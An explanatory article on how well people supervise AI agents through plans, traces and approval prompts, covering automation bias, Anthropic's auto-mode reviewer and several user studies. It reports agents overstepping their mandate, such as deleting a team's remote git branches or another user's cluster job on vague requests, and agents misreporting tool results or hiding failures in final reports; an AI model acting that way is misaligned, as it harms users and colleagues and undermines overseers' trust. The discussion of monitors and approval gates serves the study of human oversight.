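# How well people supervise autonomous systems through natural language

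## What supervising a system through language involves

In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior. Report of a Workshop*, Sheridan and Hennessy defined supervisory control roughly as starting, watching and adjusting a process that otherwise runs by itself. For decades, the people who did this worked mostly in control rooms and cockpits, but people now do it elsewhere too. For example, a programmer asks software to tidy a project. The software works through dozens of steps, writing in ordinary English what it intends to do, what it is doing and what it has done, while the programmer reads and sometimes replies.

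An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools, other software or a robot body. The *supervisor* is the person responsible for approving, watching, correcting or accepting its work. Often the supervisor is also the user who wanted the task done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the same person then pursues a goal of their own, grants permissions, judges whether each step is safe and tries to foresee what it might lead to.

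A text from HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. With a language agent, most of these become reading and writing. The person programs the agent by typing a request. The agent usually drafts the *plan*, a list, written in advance, of the steps it says it will take. The person monitors the agent by reading the *trace*, the system's displayed record of its steps, stated reasons and evidence, and intervenes by sending a message or answering at a *checkpoint*, where the system must wait for a person's decision. An *approval prompt* is a narrow kind of checkpoint that asks the person to allow or refuse one specific action.

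### From gauges to sentences

*Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) described the displays of earlier control rooms as large arrays of meters and gauges, or large situation boards. A pressure gauge can stick or drift, but its reading comes from the pressure in the pipe. It stays in the same place on the panel, and an operator who knows the panel will notice if it goes dead.

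An agent's account of its work has none of these properties by default. The model that chose the action also describes it and selects what to mention. If it leaves out a step, the account reads just as well. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens supervisory control to working through a talented assistant, and observes that the operator must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether to step in. The supervisor of a language agent has to make the same estimate, largely from what the agent has written about itself.

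Most accounts are probably just incomplete, but some are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues collect other researchers' examples of stated reasoning that does not match what drove the action, misreported tool results, and final reports that conceal a failure. Readers get little warning of these errors from the prose, because people tend to take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy.

A trace usually mixes two kinds of material that deserve different levels of trust. The commands an agent ran and the output they produced are records of what happened, while the sentences explaining them are the agent's own account. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic applied this distinction to an automatic reviewer that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a person's place. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the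 agent's prose so that the agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and found that restoring the prose and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. This finding is only suggestive for human readers, because the reviewer was a language model and the test set held only 52 real cases.

Gauges can also mislead. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) noted that an automatic controller can camouflage a failure by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the trend is beyond control. A supervisor can ask an agent, unlike a gauge, why it did something, but the answer is more testimony from the agent.

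Language also makes the supervisor's instructions less precise. Unlike a valve setting of 40 per cent, which has one meaning, "Cancel my job", typed to an agent on a shared computing cluster, does not identify which job to cancel. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.

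### "Clean up old branches"

Another case from the same log involves branches, the parallel versions of a shared project's code that programmers keep in a system such as git. A branch can exist on one programmer's own machine (a local branch) or on the server that the whole team uses (a remote branch). Deleting a local branch normally affects only that programmer, but deleting a remote one removes it for everybody.

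A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match certain names, and issued a delete command. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, that the action was destructive and irreversible, and that the user may have meant only local branches.

Suppose the agent had first written a plan, probably with three steps: list the branches, find the stale ones, and delete them. Nothing in this plan is false, and it matches the request because it only restates it in more words. To catch the error at this stage, the supervisor would have to notice that the plan doesn't specify where the branches are, which requires knowing that branches are kept in two places and that colleagues depend on one of them. The plan also leaves "old" undefined, which could mean untouched for months, already merged into the main version, or left over from a finished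 release. A plan that named the server, the rule for "old" and the branches themselves would be far easier to judge.

An approval prompt would have come later and been more exact. It might have shown the command `git push origin --delete` followed by a branch name. Git deletes branches on the server with `push`, the command people otherwise use to upload work. A supervisor who knows this sees at once that the command affects more than their own machine, while one who doesn't will see the word "delete", remember asking for something like that, and approve it. If the command contains a pattern in place of names, even an expert must first list what the pattern matches to know what will be deleted.

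A supervisor who clicks to approve an action can also mistake a general request for specific permission. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automatic reviewer had let through, it found that in most cases the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action's full scope. Under the reviewer's written rules, which are stricter than its behaviour, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A human supervisor could apply the same test here, because the user had asked for a clean-up and the agent had chosen the server, the pattern and the batch deletion.

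If the agent doesn't prompt the supervisor before deleting the branches, the supervisor can still correct it during the run with a message such as "only the ones on my laptop". The trace shows the problem when the agent lists the branches, because the names would typically start with `origin/`, the usual label for the server's copies. The supervisor has to be reading at that moment, know what the prefix means and send the message before the agent runs its next command, which may take only seconds. After the deletion, the message is too late, and the supervisor would need to ask for the branches to be restored, which depends on whether anyone still has a copy of the work.

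Finally, the supervisor checks the finished task. The agent's closing message might read "I removed the old branches", which would be true. But to find the error, the supervisor must compare the branch list on the server with one from before the run, or with their own memory of who was working on what. This check comes after the harm, but it is still worth doing early. If colleagues still have copies on their machines, a deletion described as irreversible may take only an afternoon to repair.

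The agent may have understood the goal and overstepped, or it may have mistaken shared branches for the user's own. Anthropic treats the first as overeager behaviour and the second as an honest mistake, and its short account of the case could fit either. The supervisor can determine the cause later, since the action to stop is the same.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

Judging how well someone supervises a system requires counting the outcomes of many decisions. Each plan, action or result is either faulty or sound, and the supervisor either rejects or accepts it. The four combinations take their names from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty that *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains for research on attention.

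| | Supervisor rejects it | Supervisor accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **It is faulty** | Hit | Miss |
| **It is sound** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The last term is confusing here because the supervisor correctly rejects the idea that something is wrong, so the action goes ahead.

The *detection rate* is the share of faulty items that the supervisor catches, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the supervisor wrongly rejects, or false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections. In an invented case, 10 of 200 actions are faulty, and the supervisor stops 6 of those and 19 of the 190 sound ones. The detection rate is 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate is only 10 per cent, but 19 of the 25 refusals are needless. When faults are rare, this happens even to careful people, which is one reason refusing can come to feel like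 a waste of time.

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, because a supervisor who refuses everything detects every fault, and one who approves everything never raises a false alarm. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that a falling detection rate can mean that people have become either worse at telling faults from sound items or more reluctant to report faults.

*Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, so it falls in the "miss" cell. *Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. The task matters because months of faultless tidying on one laptop are good grounds for trusting the agent to tidy that laptop, but weak evidence about what it will do on a shared server. A supervisor can also trust a system too little, which leads to false alarms and lost time.

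### Complacency, automation bias and the vigilance decrement

Researchers have three names for the ways in which a capable person ends up missing a fault, and writers often blur them.

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants, usually after it has been reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some proper standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. The standard matters because checking a system only occasionally may be sensible if its errors are rare and do little harm.

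*Automation bias* means following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation. This effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them, and it can occur without automation. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its experimental study to Norman Mackworth's 1948 work. Researchers still disagree about its cause.

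In the branch example, a complacent supervisor never opens the command because the last thirty were fine. A supervisor showing automation bias opens it and reads the agent's note that the branches are unused, but accepts the note without checking the project's history. The vigilance decrement would explain why someone who has been reading the trace carefully for forty minutes misses the crucial line. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues say that incorrect advice from the machine triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. An agent can make both errors in one message by wrongly describing a branch as unused and failing to mention that it is shared.

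The distinction affects which remedies might work. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, but urging people to pay attention did nothing. A break would not obviously help someone who had no intention of opening the command. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention and that simple practice does not overcome it. According to the review, automation bias resists training and instructions, and experts are prone to both problems. The review also treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping products of how people allocate attention, so real cases will not always fit one category. All of this evidence predates language agents by more than a decade.

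### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge gives the classic explanation of why supervision is harder than it looks. Her paper is an argument with supporting studies rather than an experiment, and its examples are industrial plants and flight decks. In her account, a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and they include the hardest part of the job, which is to notice when the automatic system has gone wrong and take over from it.

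Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while novices make it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a novice. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without use, and it develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

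Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly hasn't had time to do this. Take-overs happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier load.

Bainbridge concluded from vigilance research that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so a person can't be relied on simply to watch the system and call for help. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because it decides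 better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for checking its decisions, except to judge in a general way whether they look acceptable. She called this an impossible task. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the largest investment in training that person.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a longer plan. The difference is real, but their evidence of lost ability is still early. It relies on self-reports and on work such as a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a language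 model, a task quite different from catching a bad command.

The argument applies only partly here. Reading a plan doesn't require a plant operator's fine manual timing, though the knowledge of git that would have saved the branches is the sort that fades, or never forms, when an agent types all the commands. The impossible task is also less impossible here, because the user knows what "clean up" was supposed to mean, while the agent can only guess. Time may be the largest difference. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but had difficulty under it. A chemical reaction continues while the operator thinks, whereas an agent can wait at a checkpoint for as long as the supervisor likes, provided that someone has put the checkpoint before the right action.

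## Choosing which actions a person must approve

An agent can stop for approval before every step, only when it has finished, or at selected steps in between. Coding agents have tended to ask before every step, and Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Agents that book hotels or fill shopping carts tend to stop only when they have finished. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried nine agents and found that most carried out the whole task without asking the user to confirm anything. Those that paused did so because they were stuck, for example without a password, not to let the user check their work.

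A person who has to approve every step may as well do the job themselves, as one of Zhou's participants complained. If they approve only the final result, an early mistake can spoil everything built on it, and it is too late to stop a deletion or an email. Requiring approval only at selected steps can avoid both problems, but the best selection depends on what the checks are for, since a schedule that saves the user time can leave out the check that would have prevented a disaster.

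### Scheduling checks to save time

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four, thinking aloud throughout. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

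Users dealt with errors similarly across tasks. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they reviewed the run from the beginning to find the first bad step (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated that step and everything after it (redo). All 40 runs reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and the screenshots. In one run, the list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

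The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step takes equally long to inspect and redo, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + P(no error up to j) × B(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + B(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *f* the time to tell the agent what to fix, and *r* the time for the agent to redo one step. B(j) is the expected time remaining after step *j* if the user chooses the best next checkpoint. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance of no error up to *j* is *p* raised to the power *j* − *i*. The last step always has a check, so an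 algorithm can start there and work backwards, finding the best next checkpoint for each position.

In the paper's image-editing simulations, confirming takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 10 seconds, and the agent gets each step right 91 per cent of the time. With these values, in a 12-step task with one check at the end, an error at step 2 means redoing 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. The extra check saves 80 seconds whenever one of the first four steps goes wrong, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. It therefore saves roughly 25 seconds on average and takes 10 seconds to do.

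Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end, with the error in the same place both times. Average time fell by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The saving came mostly from tasks with early errors, which took about 29 per cent less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2 per cent less, and those with late errors took 4.5 per cent longer because of the extra checks.

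Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the saving applies to an agent that nearly always fails somewhere. The main experiment did not compare the schedule with checking every step, or with checkpoints that a sensible designer might pick by hand. The researchers also simulated random checkpoints, and the best of these schedules took only slightly longer than the model's. This suggests that when all steps are equally reliable, choosing the right number of checks matters more than placing them exactly.

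The model also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, but participants booking hotels couldn't always tell whether a more expensive hotel with better transport was an error. More seriously, the formula has no term for errors that the user looks at and approves. It also counts only time. Zhou and colleagues recognise that wrongly deleting a file is worse than losing the seconds needed to repeat the step, and they suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. These checkpoints matter more as agents improve. In their simulation of a 16-step task, an agent that was right 70 per cent of the time or less needed a check at nearly every step, but one that was right 99 per cent of the time needed only a single check at the end, after any deletion would already have happened.

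### What people do with approval prompts

Requiring a person's approval prevents harm only if that person refuses the harmful action. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gave a figure of 97 per cent. By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

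Neither figure measures how many errors people catch, although people may well think about plans and approve commands with little thought. Someone who rejects a plan may want a smaller change, a different software library or another draft, and the rejection rate doesn't separate these preferences from faults in the plan. The approval rate is ambiguous too, since Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor with no preferences of their own would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, slightly more than the 97 per cent that people approved.

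Users' settings are better evidence of what they think of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. It said 5 per cent had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 per cent had one allowing an interpreter such as Python, which can do practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

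Other studies have also found that many people approve permission requests without reading them carefully. Of the 16 people in the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, and a higher share, 47.7 per cent, said they read permission requests carefully. About a fifth approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

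*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative approval prompts to 31. A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. People tend to report only what went wrong, so these counts don't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

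Approval at the end can also become a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to shared projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Some of the extra approval may have been deserved, since a higher approval rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers missed more faults.

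### The planted-command experiment

To measure how often people miss dangerous actions, researchers need to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured, and they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

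The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which Anthropic's automatic reviewer decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. The fall resembles a vigilance decrement, but the rate would fall the same way if the testers had stopped reading the prompts.

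Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 (about 5 per cent) of the 116 that auto mode missed. Having a person click through every prompt as well would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The result suits Anthropic, which ran the study, sells Claude Code, and published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had little reason to protect a test environment that held nothing of theirs, and some may have realized that no command could hurt them there. Programmers would probably check more carefully if an approval could delete their own database. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

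Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a difference between groups who saw it at different points, not a measured decline within individuals. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose those points at random. It also doesn't give the testers' false-alarm rate, so some of the misses may reflect a general reluctance to refuse.

Two independent experiments found much higher detection rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Those who saw a conventional prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants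 who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones. But half of the requests in Hossain's study and more than a third of the actions in Yan's were bad, and people who keep meeting bad requests have a reason to keep looking for them. Anthropic's testers met one among dozens of harmless prompts, which is closer to ordinary work, so their rate of 13.6 per cent is plausible for somebody clicking through prompts but a poor estimate for somebody who has stopped to examine one important command.

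Auto mode's 89 per cent needs similar caution because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In March, an earlier version missed 17 per cent of the 52 real oversteps in Anthropic's test set. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

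As described in March, auto mode lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. An automatic reviewer checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's, partly because edits inside the project aren't checked.

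Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to a production system (the live system that customers use). But users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if the approval prompts prevented some of it.

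Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 per cent of the planted commands. Anthropic's advice is narrower than readers might expect from its headline figures. In March it described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It repeated the advice about production systems in the August post that announced the new default. By 12 November, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

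### What one catch costs

A detection rate doesn't show whether reviewing is worth the time. For that, the supervisor also needs to know how long each decision takes and how rare dangerous actions are. The hours of reviewing per dangerous action caught are:

seconds per prompt ÷ (3,600 × share of actions that are dangerous × detection rate)

If a supervisor answers 200 prompts a day at 10 seconds each, and one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, they spend about 33 minutes a day on prompts and see a dangerous action once every five working days. All three numbers are assumptions, and the last is a guess. If the supervisor catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, as the testers did, they catch one about every 7,350 prompts, which takes 20 hours of reviewing over 37 working days, and let about six others through in that time.

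The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Change to the example | Hours of reviewing per catch |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Detection rate of 17%, as early in a session | 16 |
| Detection rate of 5%, as after 50 prompts | 56 |
| One dangerous action in 100 | 2 |
| One dangerous action in 10,000 | 204 |
| 16 seconds and 45%, as with Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt | 10 |
| 33 seconds and 76%, as with their most informative prompt | 12 |

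The result depends most on how rare dangerous actions are, which nobody knows well. Slower reading does surprisingly well. At 33 seconds a prompt, the supervisor catches more than five times as many dangerous actions, and each catch still takes less time than in the original example. But 200 such prompts would take nearly two hours a day, which few people would keep up for a month, and the detection rate comes from volunteers who judged a dozen requests, half of them unsafe.

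False alarms add to the work of supervision. If the supervisor refused 3 per cent of prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they would refuse around 220 for each problem they caught. Some of those refusals would reflect reasonable preferences, but each would interrupt the agent and might need an explanation.

Whether 20 hours is too much depends on how much damage a dangerous action does. If the damage typically takes an afternoon to repair, as the deleted branches might, reviewing every prompt wastes time. If the action destroys customer records that nobody can restore, 20 hours is not too much, although a process that misses six cases out of seven is still a bad way to protect those records.

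Suppose a rule sends the supervisor only 10 of the 200 daily actions, and those 10 include nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. The supervisor spends a minute on each and catches half of the dangerous actions they see. They review for 10 minutes a day and stop 45 per cent of all dangerous actions. Each catch takes under two hours of review, so it is worth preventing even an action that would take an afternoon to repair.

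These numbers are also invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Selective approval works only if the rule picks out enough of the dangerous actions and the supervisor uses the extra time to review them more carefully. If the rule picked out only half of the dangerous actions, and the supervisor did no better than the testers despite the extra time, each catch would take about 12 hours and 93 per cent of dangerous actions would get through.

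Clicking through every prompt as a backup to auto mode looks much worse. The testers caught only 6 dangerous actions beyond the 937 that auto mode caught. At that rate, with 10 seconds a prompt and one dangerous action in 1,000, each additional catch would take about 490 hours. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even with ten times as many, each additional catch would take about 49 hours.

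### Where to put the checkpoints

Reversible actions are good candidates for running without approval. If an agent edits a file in a project that keeps every earlier version, the supervisor can review all the changes together afterwards and undo the bad ones. Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey had similar preferences: 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2 per cent were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment. But an action is reversible only if somebody notices the problem while it can still be undone. An edit to the script that updates a live website is harmless until the script runs, so approval should come before the run.

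Actions that are rare, hard to undo and could cause severe harm should always require a person's approval, however reliable the agent has been. Examples include deleting shared data, changing a production system, making a large payment and sending confidential files outside the organisation. Because these actions are rare, the supervisor can spend several minutes on each. A schedule designed to save time would drop many of these checks as the agent improved, so the designer should make them mandatory and use the schedule only for checks on other actions.

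Severe actions that happen many times a day are harder to supervise, because a person who must approve 50 of them will soon stop reading the requests. It's usually better to change the work than to add prompts. The designer can keep backups so that deletions are reversible, give the agent a copy of the data, or combine 50 similar requests into one list. Willison wants to run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm, which removes the need for some decisions. If none of this is possible, an automatic reviewer can screen the actions and pass on the doubtful ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that isolation protects the user only if somebody has configured it correctly, and that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue by quietly widening what the agent may do.

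People are reluctant to commit to standing rules, even though these could spare them repeated questions. Yan asked 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the actions came up. They then blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, while people who had no rules and were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

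Some of those approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. One of the actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and every rule-setting participant who saw the prompt approved it, perhaps because they wanted the call made. Participants also weren't assigned fully at random, since Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Still, an "ask" rule leaves people with just as many decisions to make, and it may make them feel they have already dealt with the risk.

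The experiment also found no sign that fewer prompts make people more careful. In a third group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the 7, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, as the drop that Anthropic saw came after 50. For now, the time saved is a stronger reason to use fewer prompts than any proven gain in attention.

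Approval rules work better when they are narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks*, the experimental system limited each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary button gave unrestricted use of the tool. Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. They would also let users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach, since otherwise the agent may look for another way to do what the user just refused.

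A rule must also sort actions by their consequences, which are often unclear from a command's name. Yan had a language model sort software tools into categories from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked. For the few actions that would be catastrophic, a list that a person has checked is safer than a model's classification.

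An action can be categorized correctly and still be dangerous because of an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this action gives the supervisor no reason to object. The checkpoint is in the right place, but the supervisor also needs to see where the file's contents came from.

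One experiment compared four versions of the approval prompt. People approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe actions with the plain prompt, 43.3 per cent when they saw the exact details of the action, and 32.5 per cent when they also saw the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth version, which stated the combined consequence of those steps, lowered unsafe approvals to 24.2 per cent, but with 20 people per version, that last improvement could be chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. A detailed prompt is therefore worth using before an action with severe consequences, but hardly before every file edit.

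Under these rules, an agent told to "clean up old branches" may list branches and delete local ones whose work also exists elsewhere, but deleting from the server needs a checkpoint. If there are 40 branches, separate prompts would encourage the supervisor to approve each one quickly. The agent could instead list all 40 names in one prompt, state that the branches are on the team's server, and show when each last changed and whether its work exists elsewhere. Spending five minutes on that list would still take less time than answering 40 prompts at 10 seconds each.

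## Reviewing a plan before it runs

A plan is the easiest thing for a supervisor to correct, because the agent hasn't acted yet and changing a line takes seconds. People also seem more willing to object to plans than to single actions, since Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see. But objecting helps only if the plan is faulty, and in one large experiment people were no more suspicious of faulty plans than of sound ones.

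### A worked review

The reviewer compares the plan with the goal, looks for missing constraints, checks the assumptions behind each step, marks the irreversible steps, then edits and approves the plan. This order is mostly common sense, but an invented example shows where the review gets difficult.

The manager of a charity types: "Email last year's donors their tax receipts. Leave out anyone who has asked us not to email them." The agent answers with a plan:

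1. Export every donation made last year from the donor database.
2. Add up the donations for each donor.
3. Remove donors who have unsubscribed from the newsletter.
4. Create a receipt for each remaining donor.
5. Email the receipts and record them as sent.

The plan passes a quick comparison with the goal. It covers last year's donors, the receipts and the people to leave out, and the steps are in a sensible order.

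The fault is in step 3, which relies on the newsletter's list of unsubscribed readers. That list leaves out donors who asked the charity by phone or letter not to email them, whose requests the staff typed into the notes on their records. To notice this, the manager has to compare the wording of the constraint ("asked us not to email them") with the wording of the step ("unsubscribed from the newsletter") and know where the charity keeps such requests. The agent has replaced the constraint with a similar one that is easier to look up, which is harder to spot than a missing constraint.

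The manager then asks what has to be true for each step to work. Step 1 assumes that "last year" means the calendar year, although the tax year may end on a different date. Step 2 assumes that each donor has only one record. Either assumption could be correct, and the manager can find out by checking the database or asking a colleague.

Only step 5 cannot be undone. The first four steps produce files that the manager can throw away, so the checkpoint belongs between steps 4 and 5. People already seem to care whether an action can be undone. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent called OpenClaw, found that irreversibility mattered more than the stakes of a task. This may partly be a reaction to OpenClaw itself, which sent emails without showing them to anyone first.

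The manager changes step 3 to "Remove donors who have unsubscribed from the newsletter, and donors whose notes say not to email them", and adds a line before step 5: "Show me the recipients and the people you removed, and wait." A careless edit can introduce mistakes, so the manager should reread the plan before approving it. For example, "Remove donors with a note on their record" would also drop everyone whose note records a change of address.

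### What happened when people edited plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this kind of review improves results. The researchers recruited 347 people online and kept 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who had produced several very poor plans. Participants worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation, so no real money or bookings were involved.

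The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Only the plans for the first three contained faults.

The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they supervised the run. About half could add, delete, rewrite or split steps, while the others had to accept the plan as written. About half of each group saw every action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it or choose a different action themselves. For the rest, the plan ran automatically. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

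The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered all the requirements and gave all the necessary details. The last four columns of the table show how often the task ended correctly, depending on where the user took part.

| Task | Original plan's grade | Average grade after editing | Neither stage | Run only | Plan only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
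| Credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
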